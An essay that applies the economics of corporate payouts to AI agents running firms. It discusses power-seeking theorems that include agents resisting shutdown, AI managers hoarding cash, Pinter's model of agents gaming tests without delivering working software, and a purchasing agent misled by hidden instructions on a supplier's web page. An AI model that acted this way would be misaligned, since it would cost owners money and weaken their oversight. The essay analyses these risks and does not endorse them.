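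The owner's instruction may make these figures hard to act on. In 1935 Alfred Sloan, the chairman of General Motors, promised stockholders "the largest possible share of the earnings consistent with the needs of the business". The policy was sensible, but a business always has some use for money, so an AI agent with that instruction could retain everything for years and give a good reason each time. A rule that it must pay out any money it cannot expect to invest at 8 per cent would be tighter, though the agent would still be estimating the return itself.

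### When a whole economy reinvests too much

Economists have worried about the same thing in whole economies. An economy can accumulate so much capital that maintaining and expanding its factories and buildings uses more output than they contribute. Economists call such an economy dynamically inefficient. Its people could consume part of the capital today and still have as much to consume in every later year.

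Abel, Mankiw and colleagues (1989), in *Assessing Dynamic Efficiency*, devised a test that needs only two figures for each year, the income from capital (profit, rent and interest) and the amount invested. The economy is efficient if capital income always exceeds investment by at least some fixed share of the capital's value, and inefficient if capital income always falls short by such a margin. In the worked example's terms, the test shows whether b for the whole economy is below or above 1.

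An economy is inefficient when capital brings in less than the economy invests, because old people could then consume a little more without anyone else ever consuming less. Suppose they do so this year, and investment is cut to match. Next year there is slightly less capital, so output falls, and investment must fall by the same amount to keep everyone's consumption at what it would have been. The cut has to continue every year, but it shrinks as a proportion of investment and eventually fades away.

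The United States passed the test in every year from 1929 to 1985, with capital income exceeding investment by more than 8 per cent of national output. England, France, Germany, Italy, Canada and Japan also passed for 1960 to 1984. In 1984 Japan invested 28 per cent of its output and the United States 18 per cent, but Japan's capital income was also higher, at 38 per cent of output against 28.

Geerolf (2018), in *Reassessing Dynamic Efficiency*, reran the comparison with newer data and two main corrections, and got a very different answer. Self-employed people such as doctors and lawyers earn a mixture of wages and profit, and he counted more of it as wages. He also removed land rents, because nobody produced the land by investing. Abel and colleagues had considered land, using an American figure of about 5 per cent of income, and had warned that it might matter more in Japan. Geerolf put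 Japanese land rents at around 17 per cent of output. After the corrections, none of the 16 economies met the condition for efficiency, and Japan and South Korea met the condition for inefficiency.

For most of those countries, failing to meet the condition for efficiency leaves the question open, because capital income was above investment in some years and below it in others. Geerolf acknowledges that South Korea may simply have been building up its capital, and his land figures rest partly on estimates from the 1970s. In *Assessing Aggregate Tests of Efficiency for Dynamic Economies*, Barbie, Hagedorn and Kaul criticise the 1989 test for relying on strong assumptions about the future, and they find no over-accumulation in the United States using their own test. Abel and colleagues had conceded that nobody can strictly settle the matter by observing a limited period. The owner of a single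 firm has the same difficulty with a manager who promises to pay out later.

The test is also easy to pass, because an economy fails only if its owners as a group put in more than they take out. An economy in which every firm reinvested nine-tenths of its profit at 5 per cent would pass, although its owners would have lost 77 per cent of what their claims could have been worth.

### The ascended economy

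In the model that Abel and colleagues use, people's consumption equals wages plus whatever firms pay out, less any new money that investors put in. Today wages cover most of it. In 1985 American capital income was 28 per cent of output, and firms and households invested about three-fifths of that. If software did all the work and wages disappeared, investing the same share of capital income would leave people about two-fifths of output to consume, all of it from payouts. They might still be far richer if output had grown enough, but their standard of living would then depend on the payout rate, which hardly matters to someone with a salary.

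The blogger Scott Alexander described the extreme version in a 2016 essay, *Ascended Economy?* He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, its shareholders are saving for retirement, and its customers drive their children to football. Alexander then replaces these people one at a time, always for sound commercial reasons. Algorithms design the batteries and run the company, banks run only to increase their own value finance it, and the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials to other companies. In the end no people are left, and firms mine, build and trade with one another indefinitely, with output growing as fast as ever and nobody consuming any of it.

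Such an economy has no wages and no payouts, so capital income exactly equals investment. The 1989 test is inconclusive in that borderline case, but the reasoning behind it settles the matter. If someone consumed 1 per cent of the capital today, every firm would be 1 per cent smaller for ever, but no person would have less, because no person was receiving anything.

Alexander's story needs human owners to drop out, and owners who can still give instructions have every reason to demand their money first. But human ownership can shrink gradually if firms buy shares in one another. Suppose two firms each earn £100 a year from their own business and each owns 90 per cent of the other, with people owning the remaining 10 per cent of both. If both firms pay out everything they receive, the money circulates between them until people have received all of it, £100 from each firm. If both retain half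 of what they receive, people get only about £9 from each firm and each firm keeps about £91, although each manager could truthfully report paying out half its income.

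## Arguments and models of AI managers with no wants of their own

An owner loses most when a manager keeps profits for many years and earns little on them. Human managers do this out of ambition or caution. Since at least 2008, AI researchers have argued that a machine with neither would still have reasons to hold on to resources. The choice between paying the owner a dividend and keeping the cash is a simple test of that argument.

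### Why cash helps with almost any goal

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that a system good at planning towards a goal would tend to protect itself and acquire resources, unless its designers took care to prevent it. A robot whose only goal is to win at chess has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it can't win games while it is off. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the idea as instrumental convergence, the claim that some means, such as gaining resources, are useful for very different final goals. Another £40,000 would help both an agent working on a cure for a disease and one selling garden furniture, so neither argument has to assume that the machine likes money.

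If the AI manager of the firm with £40,000 of free cash flow keeps the money this year, it can still pay it out next year, buy stock with it or use it to get through a bad quarter. If it pays the money out, it cannot take it back, and must fund whatever it does next from new profits or ask the owner. Keeping the cash leaves the agent with more choices, and it has no reason to avoid delay unless its objective penalises it. The owner loses 8 per cent a year by waiting, but the agent will consider that loss only if its instruction includes it.

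### One dividend under four instructions

Suppose the £40,000 could either earn 3 per cent a year inside the firm or buy advertising that brings in £5,000 of extra sales a year. The table compares what the money adds to the agent's objective in each case.

| Instruction | If the agent pays out now | If the agent keeps the money | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold as much cash as possible in ten years | Nothing | £53,800 | Keep it |
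| Maximise revenue | Nothing | £5,000 a year in sales | Spend it |
| Maximise payouts, discounted at 8 per cent a year | £40,000 | £38,100, if it pays out a year later | Pay |
| Pay the owner £10,000 every quarter | Four payments met | Four payments missed | Pay |

An agent that maximises final cash would keep the money even in an account that paid no interest, because any payout lowers its score. The revenue maximiser can use cash only to buy sales, so it would spend its whole balance on advertising that loses money, much as the managers in Stulz's model invest all spare cash. An owner who watched only for a growing bank balance would miss this spending.

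Maximising discounted payouts is the goal closest to what the owner wants, and it is where the argument for keeping cash is weakest, mainly because discounting favours earlier payment. If the owner asks for the largest total payout without discounting later payments, £40,000 held back now grows to £41,200 next year and more the year after, so the agent pays out only when it reaches a deadline. If there is no deadline, it never pays, although each postponement raises the total it expects to pay.

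Even with the right discount rate, the agent may have a good reason to keep some cash. Suppose the firm's future payouts are worth £500,000 today, and holding the £40,000 for another year would cut the chance that the firm fails that year from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The lower risk is worth about £5,000 to the owner and the delay costs about £1,900, so the agent should wait, as it should even if the risk fell by only 0.4 of a percentage point. An agent that overestimates the reduction in risk by that much would hold the money back every year, and the owner would find it hard to prove the estimate wrong.

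The main attraction of a fixed payment schedule is that it leaves the agent almost nothing to decide. Its weakness, as with the Fairfaxes' £425 rent, is that payments don't rise with income. If the firm's free cash flow doubles to £80,000, the agent can make every payment and still keep half the money in the firm. An owner who instead asks for all free cash flow must again rely on the agent's estimates of what its projects will earn.

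### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Alexander Turner and four co-authors gave a mathematical version of the instrumental argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019, revised 2021). Their model is a Markov decision process, a simplified world with a finite set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. An optimal policy is a plan that collects the most reward, with later reward counting for less. Roughly, a state gives an agent power if the agent could do well from there under a wide range of reward functions.

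The dividend decision illustrates the proof. If the agent pays out, the owner has the money. If the agent keeps it, the firm can end up with a bigger shop, a new product or a larger reserve. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these four outcomes, and each is a different reward function. In 18 of them, the best outcome requires keeping the cash, so keeping it is optimal for three-quarters of the reward functions.

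Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this count. If the options that follow one action include a copy of the options that follow another, then for any reward function, at least as many reshufflings of its values among the states favour the first action as favour the second. Turner and colleagues also show that many environments in which someone can shut the agent down have this structure, because a shutdown leaves the agent with hardly any options.

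The count gives every reshuffling equal weight, but an owner doesn't choose an agent's goal at random. Paying out is best in six of the 24 cases, and an owner who asks for a dividend is trying to pick one of those six. The theorem gives her reason to worry only if training and instructions fail to produce the goal she intended and produce a fairly arbitrary one instead. Power in this sense is also usually harmless. A shop with £40,000 in reserve has more of it than a shop with none, and that need not make anyone else worse off.

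The 2021 result also covers only optimal policies, whereas developers train agents by trial and error. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extend the result to a much wider class of decision-makers, including any whose choices depend on the expected utility of outcomes. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), limits the prediction to trained systems that optimise the reward they were trained on. He has since argued that trained systems do not optimise reward. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, treats this as a caution against applying the theorems to trained systems, and leaves open whether today's most advanced models represent shutdown as undesirable.

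Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) argues that the leading power-seeking theorems face five challenges. His *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) finds that none of the leading defences establishes instrumental convergence strongly enough to support the claim that AI systems will seek power over humanity. J. Dmitri Gallow asked what rational agents with randomly chosen desires would do. He found biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping their desires unchanged, and towards choices that leave more options later, but no general bias towards acquiring resources.

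Gallow's results are only partly reassuring for an owner, because a cash reserve both reduces the role of chance and leaves more choices for later. But this kind of bias matters mostly when nothing else settles whether to keep the money. An agent with a clear and effective instruction to pay out £40,000 would not be swayed by it, whereas an agent told to "run the business well" might be. Critics have also pointed out that the theorems generally do not apply where chance affects the outcome, or in states from which the agent can take an action and then reverse it, and both conditions are common in running a shop.

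### Christiano, Hanson and the size of the rents

In 2019, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a slower danger with two parts. In one, AI systems pursue measurable proxies that gradually diverge from what people want. In the other, some systems seek influence, doing their jobs well to earn more responsibility and gathering resources as they work. An AI business manager that works hard, reports rising profits and never fully pays them out would fit either part.

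The economist Robin Hanson replied that Christiano's story described an ordinary agency problem. Economists measure such problems by the agency rent, the amount an agent gets above the minimum needed to get the work done. Their models usually produce modest rents, but Hanson thought the story required rents so large that people would end up worse off than if they had never delegated. He put the burden of argument on anyone who claimed that AI would differ radically from the cases economists had studied. He also compared AI systems to slaves, whose earnings above subsistence went mostly to their owners.

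Christiano answered that his scenario required only rents of the normal size. The harm would come later, when AI systems had accumulated enough to have more influence over the future than people did. He and Hanson agreed that an AI system would get rich from rents.

In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined how far the economic models transfer, and consulted several contract theorists. They found four obstacles:

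- Most models assume that the principal (here, the owner) knows every action the agent could take. Such models cannot show whether an agent will do something its owner never thought of.
- Few models have a principal who is less capable than the agent. After a long search they found two.
- Results change a great deal with small changes in the assumptions, so a modest rent in one setting says little about another.
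- Nearly all the models assume that courts will enforce the contract.

They were less concerned that an AI agent draws no wage, since computing power could replace the wage in the equations. They concluded that the models are consistent with AI agents obtaining some rents but do not address what the agents would do with them. (They had first written that agents would inevitably obtain rents, but withdrew this after a reader pointed to a standard model in which the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and the agent obtains none.) Competition between many copies of an agent would probably push rents down, while harder tasks and weaker monitoring would push them up.

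However, rent is the wrong measure for an owner waiting to be paid. The honest manager who retained half the profit and reinvested it at 5 per cent earned no rent, but he cost his owner £341 on a firm worth £1,250, and nobody received that £341. Hanson's evidence of modest rents therefore offers some reassurance about theft but less about retention, where the loss belongs to the part of agency cost that Jensen and Meckling called residual loss.

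Carlier and Davidson also noted that an AI system may find it hard to save rents for later, because people switch some systems off after each task. An AI manager of a company doesn't face this limit, because the money stays in the company's account whether or not the software is running, and the next version of the agent can use it.

### Limits on firm size

How much a manager ought to retain depends on how large a firm can grow before further growth stops being profitable. Since the 1930s, economists have explained why one firm does not produce everything by the costs of coordinating people and keeping them honest and busy. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, suggest that these obstacles are intrinsic to humans and may not hold back AI. People can pass on only part of what they know, and only slowly, whereas software agents can exchange information almost instantly. Most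 people dislike work, but developers can in principle design an agent's reward so that it has no reason to shirk. Agents also generate data as they work, which can improve every copy of them. In one model they describe, as the costs of organisation fall, the economy shifts suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate in many industries.

This would remove the limit that the size and skill of the management team puts on growth, which is one of two limits in Marris's theory. In the earlier example, a firm growing at g per cent a year earned 20 − g²/5 pounds on every £100 of capital. If AI management made growth cheaper, so that the firm earned 20 − g²/8, the best growth rate for the owners would rise from about 3 per cent to about 5.5 per cent, and their shares would be worth £238 instead of £217. They should then receive about two-thirds of the profit instead of five-sixths.

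An owner might therefore be right to accept lower payouts from an AI manager than from a human one. But the same change lets a growth-maximising manager push growth further, to about 9.3 per cent, at which point the owners receive nothing. Low payouts would then be a weaker warning sign, even though they could hide more damage.

Hadfield and Koh compare an agent's reward to a contract, which can never cover every situation. They conclude that we cannot be sure what a trained agent is optimising, so they do not assume that the agents would serve their owners.

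### Divergence without interests

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, assume that an artificial agent has no interests of its own, which is the assumption most favourable to the owner. They argue that its decisions would still differ from what the owner would have chosen, for three reasons. Nobody can write down an objective completely, so an agent told to resolve customer complaints quickly may close them unresolved. The agent also acts on information that the owner never sees and might have rejected. And the owner usually sees the results but not the actions and reasoning that produced them.

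The main example is a purchasing agent at a manufacturer, which is allowed to place orders of up to 50,000 rupees each. A supplier's web page contains hidden advice to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows it and buys at 20 per cent above the market price forty times before anyone reviews the orders. If every order were at the limit, the firm would have spent 2 million rupees and overpaid by about 333,000. The agent gains nothing from the overpayment, which goes to the supplier. A clerk could make the same mistake, but would place only one bad order, while the agent repeats it until somebody intervenes.

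Incentive pay is useless against losses of this kind, which leaves monitoring and limits on what the agent may do. Darapaneni and colleagues offer a simple model of how much to monitor. Let a be the share of actions that nobody reviews, c the cost of reviewing one action and h the expected harm from an unreviewed one. Harm grows with a at a rate β, because errors feed into later actions that nobody checks either. The cost per action is then

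c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

and it is lowest at a = (c − h)/(2βh), if that falls between 0 and 1. With β at 1.5, a review that costs £1 and an expected harm of 30p, the owner should leave about 78 per cent of actions unreviewed. If the harm is 80p, the figure falls to 8 per cent, and once the harm exceeds £1 she should review everything. These parameters are illustrations, and the book acknowledges that nobody has estimated them for real agents.

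By this reasoning an owner should review every payout decision. There are only four a year, and investing £40,000 at 3 per cent when she requires 8 costs her £25,000, far more than an afternoon with an accountant. But reviewing each of thousands of small purchases could easily cost more than it saves. An agent with no interests could therefore pay out all the cash left at the end of each quarter while its routine spending steadily reduced that amount.

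Losses also build up when agents pass work to other agents. If each handover preserves 97 per cent of what the owner intended, about 14 per cent is lost after five handovers and about 26 per cent after ten. One remedy is to give each agent no more authority than the one before it had. This limits the harm at each step but does not make the instruction clearer.

### Pinter's model of a divided agent

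In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Gabor Pinter of the Bank for International Settlements examines whether market forces could discipline an agent that pursues a proxy. In the model economy, each firm has a fixed amount of AI capacity, and an agent splits it between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing performance tests without delivering working software. The owner knows the agent's objective but cannot enforce how it uses the capacity.

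The objective is the firm's expected profit plus a proxy score, ψ·log(1 + b/b₀), where b is the capacity that the agent diverts, ψ is the weight on the score, and b₀ sets how quickly the gain from diverting more capacity shrinks. Another unit of diverted capacity adds ψ/(b₀ + b) to the score, and the agent diverts capacity until that equals the expected profit it gives up on the last unit.

Let ψ be 30 and b₀ be 10. If another unit of useful work adds 2 to profit, the agent diverts 5 units, because 30/(10 + 5) = 2. If useful work adds 3, it diverts none, because even the first diverted unit adds only 30/10 = 3. If useful work adds 2 but people expect to lose 20 per cent of profits in some general disaster, that work is worth only 1.6 to the agent, and it diverts 8.75 units.

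The same agent with the same objective behaves perfectly at one firm and badly at another. An owner who watches it while useful work is profitable learns little about what it will do when good opportunities run out. The problem Jensen described arises in firms with plenty of resources and few good uses for them. Pinter's agent would also divert most there, although it doesn't care about power or promotion.

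Market prices restrain the agent. When agents across the economy divert capacity, less of it remains for useful work. Firms then want fewer workers, since workers and AI services complement each other, and wages fall until everyone has a job again. Cheaper labour and scarcer AI services both make the remaining useful capacity more profitable at the margin, so each agent gives up more profit by diverting another unit. Pinter calls this price discipline. It works only because the agent gives some weight to profit, and it doesn't restore the output already lost.

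Pinter assumes that diversion raises the chance of an event that destroys part of everyone's income. As an example of unauthorised actions spreading beyond one firm, Pinter cites the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which AI agents broke into another company's systems. The loss reduces profits but doesn't affect the proxy score, because an agent can pass a test today even if the software earns nothing tomorrow. So the more diversion agents expect elsewhere, the less they value useful work.

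These two forces can produce two stable outcomes. In Pinter's illustration, the agents divert about 3 per cent of capacity in the good outcome and about 87 per cent in the bad one. There is a third solution at 35 per cent, but small errors in expectations push the economy away from it. The chance of the common loss is about 14 per cent in the good outcome and 99 per cent in the bad one. Price discipline still operates in the bad outcome, where another unit of useful capacity adds about five times as much to profit as it does in the good one. But people can expect to keep only about 2 per cent of that profit, compared with 86 per cent in the good outcome, so the agents keep diverting capacity.

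The illustration assumes a disaster that destroys 99 per cent of income, so it shows that a bad outcome is possible but not that it is likely. To get more plausible magnitudes, Pinter asked four language models, three times each, to assess a hypothetical population of 10,000 software firms. Their central answers imply that agents would divert between 1.0 and 6.6 per cent of capacity, and that there would be only one stable outcome.

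This is weak evidence that diversion would be low. The models were asked, in effect, how much agents would divert if there were no common loss, and Pinter acknowledges that low diversion is largely an input to the calculation. The calculation adds that common risk raises diversion by at most about an eighth of a percentage point. The models also supplied 36 scenarios, and in two of them the chance of a common loss came out at about 68 and 83 per cent. All the answers came from the kind of system whose behaviour was in question.

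An owner can also act directly by paying for checks, such as hidden tests, that make the proxy score harder to earn. In the numerical example, at a marginal profit of 2, cutting ψ from 30 to 20 would stop the diversion without removing the score's appeal altogether. With the 20 per cent expected loss, she would have to cut ψ to 16.

Firms may all buy their agents from a few suppliers, and Pinter considers a single controller that runs the agents of many firms. Such a controller would notice that diverting capacity lowers the wages its firms pay. If it ran half the firms in an economy where labour receives 40 per cent of output, this wage effect would make useful work look a fifth less profitable, the same reduction as the 20 per cent expected loss. It would also notice that diversion endangers all its firms at once, which would discourage diversion. Concentration could therefore raise or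 lower diversion.

### Whether Pinter's agent can withhold profits

In Pinter's main model, the AI agent decides how to use capacity, and the owner then hires workers, sells the output and receives whatever is left after wages. All wages and dividends go to people. In another version, AI capacity builds up over the years, but households decide how much to save. The agent can reduce profits but cannot keep them in the firm, so the model covers misdirected effort but not hoarding or over-expansion.

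His rule for diversion can be adapted to cash, although this goes beyond his paper. Suppose an agent's objective counts each £1,000 it pays out as 1, and adds a score for the firm's cash balance with the same shape as the proxy score, with ψ at 30 and b₀ at 10. The agent adds to the balance until keeping another £1,000 would score no more than paying it out, which happens at £20,000. An owner could see this as a modest reserve.

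Rising prices would not discourage the agent from keeping cash. In Pinter's model, useful capacity becomes more valuable as agents divert more of it, but £1,000 paid to the owner still counts as 1 in the agent's score, however little she has received. If each £1,000 in the bank always counted for slightly more than £1,000 paid out, however large the balance, the agent would never pay her anything. The owner would have to cap the balance or set up a payout that the agent cannot stop.

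### Selection for firms that retain

All these arguments take the agent's objective as given. A different argument concerns which firms and agents would become common over time, whatever anyone intended. In a 2025 paper, the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes treat AI as software that propagates itself under natural selection. Chassang asked in 2026 whether alignment with human welfare survives in populations of interacting agents. Hadfield and Koh describe the 2023 version of Ely and Szentes's model, in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines. Some mutant machines tend to make more copies than they should, and buyers cannot perfectly tell them from the others. In every stable outcome, the mutants take over, all economic activity consists of AI producing AI, and human consumption falls to zero.

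Something similar could happen to firms without any mutation in the software, if they fund their growth from profit. Suppose two firms each earn £100. The first retains half its profit and reinvests it at 8 per cent, so it grows by 4 per cent a year. The second retains nine-tenths and reinvests it at only 5 per cent, so it grows by 4.5 per cent a year. After fifty years the first earns about £711 and the second about £903. By the value formula, the first was worth £1,250 to its owner at the start and the second £286. The second firm grows larger despite its poorer investments because it pays out so little of its profit.

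At ordinary rates of return, this kind of selection is slow. Suppose one firm in a hundred retains everything, the others pay out half, and all earn 8 per cent a year on new investment. The single firm would need about 120 years to match the other ninety-nine combined. If AI-run firms could earn 50 per cent a year on new investment, the single firm would need only about 25 years, but most owners would then want their firms to retain the money anyway.

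Firms can also grow without retaining profit. A firm with a record of paying its owners can sell new shares for roughly what its projects are worth, while a firm that never pays will struggle to sell any. If outside finance is easy to get, the firms that pay out may grow faster. The selection argument is strongest for small private businesses, because their owners seldom sell shares and they fund themselves mainly from their own profits.

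Owners can also intervene, and they have an advantage over the buyers in Ely and Szentes's model. Those buyers cannot tell a mutant machine from any other, but an owner can easily see whether a dividend has arrived, even if she cannot tell whether a missing one was justified. But owners may also reinforce selection for agents that retain earnings. Someone who runs several AI agents and copies the one whose business has grown most will tend to copy the one that retains most, and an owner who never checks the accounts will leave the money where it is.

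## What firms with spare cash did with it

Since the 1980s, economists have studied what human managers do with spare cash. This is hard to test because firms usually have spare cash when business is good, which is also when an honest manager would invest more. Researchers have therefore looked for cash that arrived for reasons unrelated to how well the business was doing, or compared firms whose owners had more or less control over managers.

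### The oil industry after 1973

Jensen supported his 1986 account of the oil industry with two studies of its spending on exploration. B. Picchi found that 30 large oil companies earned less than 10 per cent before tax on exploration and development from 1982 to 1984. Estimates of the present value of the oil and gas gained from each dollar of this spending ranged from less than 60 cents to 90 cents. John McConnell and Chris Muscarella found that, between 1975 and 1981, an oil company's shares tended to fall when it announced more exploration and to rise when it announced less. In other industries, shares tended to rise when firms announced more investment, so investors don't seem to have disliked investment in general.

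Shareholders gained when firms paid out their spare cash. Phillips and Unocal, which faced takeover threats, and Arco, which did not, each spent over $4 billion buying back between 25 and 53 per cent of their shares. They also raised dividends and cut exploration spending, and their shareholders gained between 20 and 35 per cent of the companies' market value, or $6.6 billion in all. Diamond Shamrock, by contrast, cut its dividend by 43 per cent and raised exploration spending by $100 million a year, and its market value fell by 2 per cent on the day of the announcement.

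Jensen chose an industry that fitted his theory, so this evidence can't show how common the problem is. Oil companies also had to plan years ahead, and for much of the 1970s people expected prices to keep rising. A manager who believed those forecasts would have drilled many of the same wells to benefit his shareholders, and Picchi measured the returns after the forecasts had changed. The share price evidence is harder to explain this way, because investors could see the same forecasts and still marked the companies down.

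### Eleven firms that won lawsuits

Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1994), in *What do firms do with cash windfalls?*, came closest to a clean test by looking for companies that had received a large sum of money that did not change their prospects. They used newspaper indexes for 1980 to 1986 to find 110 companies that had won or lost legal awards. They dropped any firm whose case might have affected its current business, for instance by holding back a competitor, and any whose award was small relative to its income. Eleven winners remained. Four of them had sued AT&T for monopolising parts of the telecommunications market. Pennzoil won by far the most, $2.3 billion from Texaco after tax and legal fees.

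The median award equalled 22 per cent of the firm's assets, and nearly all the firms had poor prospects. Investors valued the median firm at only 52 per cent of the book value of its assets, which suggests that another dollar invested in it would have been worth much less than a dollar. A manager working for the shareholders would have paid most of the money out, perhaps after closing some loss-making operations.

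| Use of the money | Median, as a share of the award |
|---|---|
| Buying other companies, in the year of the award and the next three | 101 per cent |
| Other investment, above earlier levels | 6 per cent |
| Increase in dividends | 0 |
| Share buybacks, above earlier levels | 15 per cent |
| Extra cash pay for the top three executives | 16 per cent |

The shares don't add up to 100 per cent because each median comes from a different firm and the firms also borrowed. The median firm's long-term debt rose by 46 per cent. The figure for acquisitions looks worse than it is because it counts every purchase, while the other rows count only increases. In the four years before their awards, the firms had already spent a median of 10 per cent of their assets on acquisitions.

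Even so, some of the purchases are hard to defend. DASA, which had made telephone equipment, bought oil wells and a credit collection business. Within two years it had sold two of its three new businesses. UNC, which had mined uranium, bought a communications carrier and started training pilots.

Some of the spending may have served the shareholders. Four of the eleven firms had discontinued operations before their awards, and ten did so afterwards. Closures are expensive. UNC's environmental clean-up cost about 54 per cent of its award, and San/Bar, another telephone equipment maker, dismissed 45 per cent of its employees and had to pay severance. An honest manager who was short of cash might well have put off closures until a windfall arrived.

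The buybacks look less innocent, because most of them removed large outside shareholders who could have challenged the managers. Berkey Photo's largest shareholder, Nimslo, held 16 per cent and planned to raise its stake to 45 per cent. Berkey bought Nimslo's shares for more than the market price, and Nimslo dropped the plan. Howell, a maker of car components, bought 21 per cent of its shares from the founder's daughter and other relatives, while the founder's son, who was chief executive, raised his holding from 30 to 53 per cent.

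Blanchard and colleagues conclude that the managers wanted their firms to survive as independent companies with themselves in charge. Holding the cash would not have achieved this, because a firm with a lot of cash attracts buyers. Managers who wanted to stay independent were safer spending it on assets such as an oil well. Three of the firms made no significant acquisitions, and all three had merged into other companies within three years.

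To see whether the spending paid off, Blanchard and colleagues compared each firm's value after three years with its likely value if it had put the money for research, investment and acquisitions into an account earning 10 per cent. The median firm was $31 million worse off, but this result is sensitive to the assumptions, and on one of the three measures the firm lost almost nothing. Pennzoil was worse off by $2 billion to $4 billion, depending on the assumptions.

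Blanchard and colleagues say their sample is too small for definitive conclusions. Most of the firms were also in some trouble before they won, so their managers had more reason than usual to worry about survival.

### Investment that follows cash flow

Studies of larger samples can rarely use windfalls. In 2006 the accounting researcher Scott Richardson instead used a statistical model to predict each firm's investment from its growth prospects and past investment, and he counted anything above the prediction as over-investment. He found it mostly in the firms with the most free cash flow, and less of it where activist shareholders were present. Because over-investment and under-investment average out to zero in such a model by design, the method can show which firms invest more than similar firms, but not whether firms in general invest too much.

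Bergstresser (2006), in *Discussion of "Overinvestment of free cash flow"*, agreed that firms' investment follows their current cash flow too closely, but found the evidence that agency problems were the cause "not convincing". A loyal manager who cannot raise outside money would show the same pattern. Suppose a firm has £60,000 of good projects each year, with £30,000 of cash this year and £60,000 next year. If no bank will lend to it, it invests £30,000 this year and £60,000 next year. Its investment rises pound for pound with its cash, even though all of that investment benefits the owners.

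### Cash-rich firms that buy other firms

Acquisitions are easier to judge because investors react within days, and their reaction gives a dollar estimate of the decision's value. In *Corporate Cash Reserves and Acquisitions*, Harford (1999) reported that cash-rich American firms were more likely than others to attempt acquisitions. They also made more diversifying acquisitions, and their targets were less likely to attract other bidders. He estimated that these bidders destroyed seven cents of value for every dollar of cash they held beyond what they needed. Operating performance declined after the mergers. Harford concluded that the evidence supported Jensen's theory.

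In *Corporate Cash Holdings and Acquisitions* (2018), Lie and Liu retested this result on 2,785 acquisitions from 1985 to 2015, compared with Harford's 487 from 1977 to 1993. Like Harford, they found that investors reacted worse to an acquisition if the buyer held more cash. Among buyers that paid in shares, holding an extra tenth of assets in cash went with a return about 0.6 percentage points lower in the three days around the announcement. Among buyers that paid in cash, the difference was about 0.04 points, which could easily be chance.

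This fits poorly with Jensen's theory, which is mainly about managers who spend spare cash. Lie and Liu offer a different explanation. Suppose a company's shares trade at £12 but are worth £10, and it wants to buy a firm for £100 million. If it pays in shares, it hands over about 8.3 million, worth £83 million. A manager acting for shareholders would do this even with plenty of cash. Investors who see a cash-rich firm pay in shares will therefore suspect that the shares are overpriced, and the price will fall. The acquisition has not destroyed that value, since the shares were never worth £12.

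Lie and Liu found that buyers that paid in shares seemed more overpriced than buyers that paid in cash. Overpricing also seemed to rise with buyers' cash holdings, although this evidence is fragile on one of the measures. They found no sign that high cash holdings led firms to make more acquisitions, and operating performance improved more after the merger when the buyer started with more cash. Average cash holdings at American firms rose from about 12 per cent of assets in the 1980s to 18 per cent in the 2000s, without an obvious matching rise in acquisitions for cash. *Cash-rich Acquirers Do Not Make Bad Acquisitions* takes the same side as Lie and Liu, but acknowledges that earlier research mostly found the opposite.

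Harford's seven cents therefore looks like weaker evidence of waste than it did in 1999. But share price reactions can also hide waste. If investors already expect a manager to waste the cash, they will have marked the shares down before he announces a deal, and they will learn little from the announcement.

### What investors pay for cash that managers control

Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith (2007), in *Corporate governance and the value of cash holdings*, estimated how much investors mark down cash before managers spend it. They compared firms with strong and weak governance, which depends on such things as takeover defences and who owns the shares. An extra dollar of cash added 42 to 88 cents to the value of a poorly governed firm, and about twice as much to the value of a well-governed one.

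An owner who values a dollar inside the firm at 42 cents expects to lose as much as if a manager took 58 cents of it. At a value of 88 cents, the equivalent loss is 12 cents. These estimates measure what investors expect, not what managers did. Doubling the top figure also gives an oddly high value of about $1.76 for a dollar in a well-governed firm. Investors might value it that highly if the firm had excellent projects and no other way to pay for them, but well-run public companies can usually raise a dollar for much less than $1.76.

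Investors also respond when a company commits itself more or less firmly to paying out cash. Jensen cites more than a dozen studies of how share prices moved when firms changed their financing. When firms replaced shares or other less binding claims with debt, prices usually rose, by between 2.2 and 21.9 per cent over two days. When firms did the reverse, prices usually fell, by up to 9.9 per cent. Interest payments lower a firm's tax bill, but prices also rose in exchanges that had no tax effect. Investors may have welcomed managers' loss of discretion over cash, as Jensen thought. They may also have taken the new debt as a sign that managers expected good profits.

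The law can also force managers to pay dividends. In 2000 Rafael La Porta and three co-authors compared dividends at about 4,000 companies in 33 countries to test two explanations for why managers pay them. If managers pay because shareholders have the legal power to make them, payouts should be higher where the law protects small shareholders better. If managers pay to earn a good name before they next sell shares, payouts should be higher where protection is weak, since a good name matters more there. Payouts were higher where protection was strong. But countries with strong shareholder rights also differ in many other ways, such as how developed their stock markets are, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the law.

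### Managers who were wrong, and managers who coasted

In 2005 Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate tested whether managers could over-invest in good faith. They classed chief executives of large American companies as overconfident if the executives repeatedly failed to reduce their personal exposure to their own firm, for example by holding on to share options that a cautious person would have exercised. Investment at these executives' firms followed cash flow more closely than at other firms, especially where the firm would otherwise have had to sell new shares. This fits the idea that overconfident managers are reluctant to sell shares that they think investors undervalue.

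An executive who knew that he was wasting money would have little reason to tie his own fortune to the result, so these executives seem to have believed in their projects. Some may have kept their options because they knew good news that investors did not, and the tax and legal rules on options also make the evidence harder to interpret. But the study suggests that honest mistakes could explain the pattern that Richardson attributed to agency problems.

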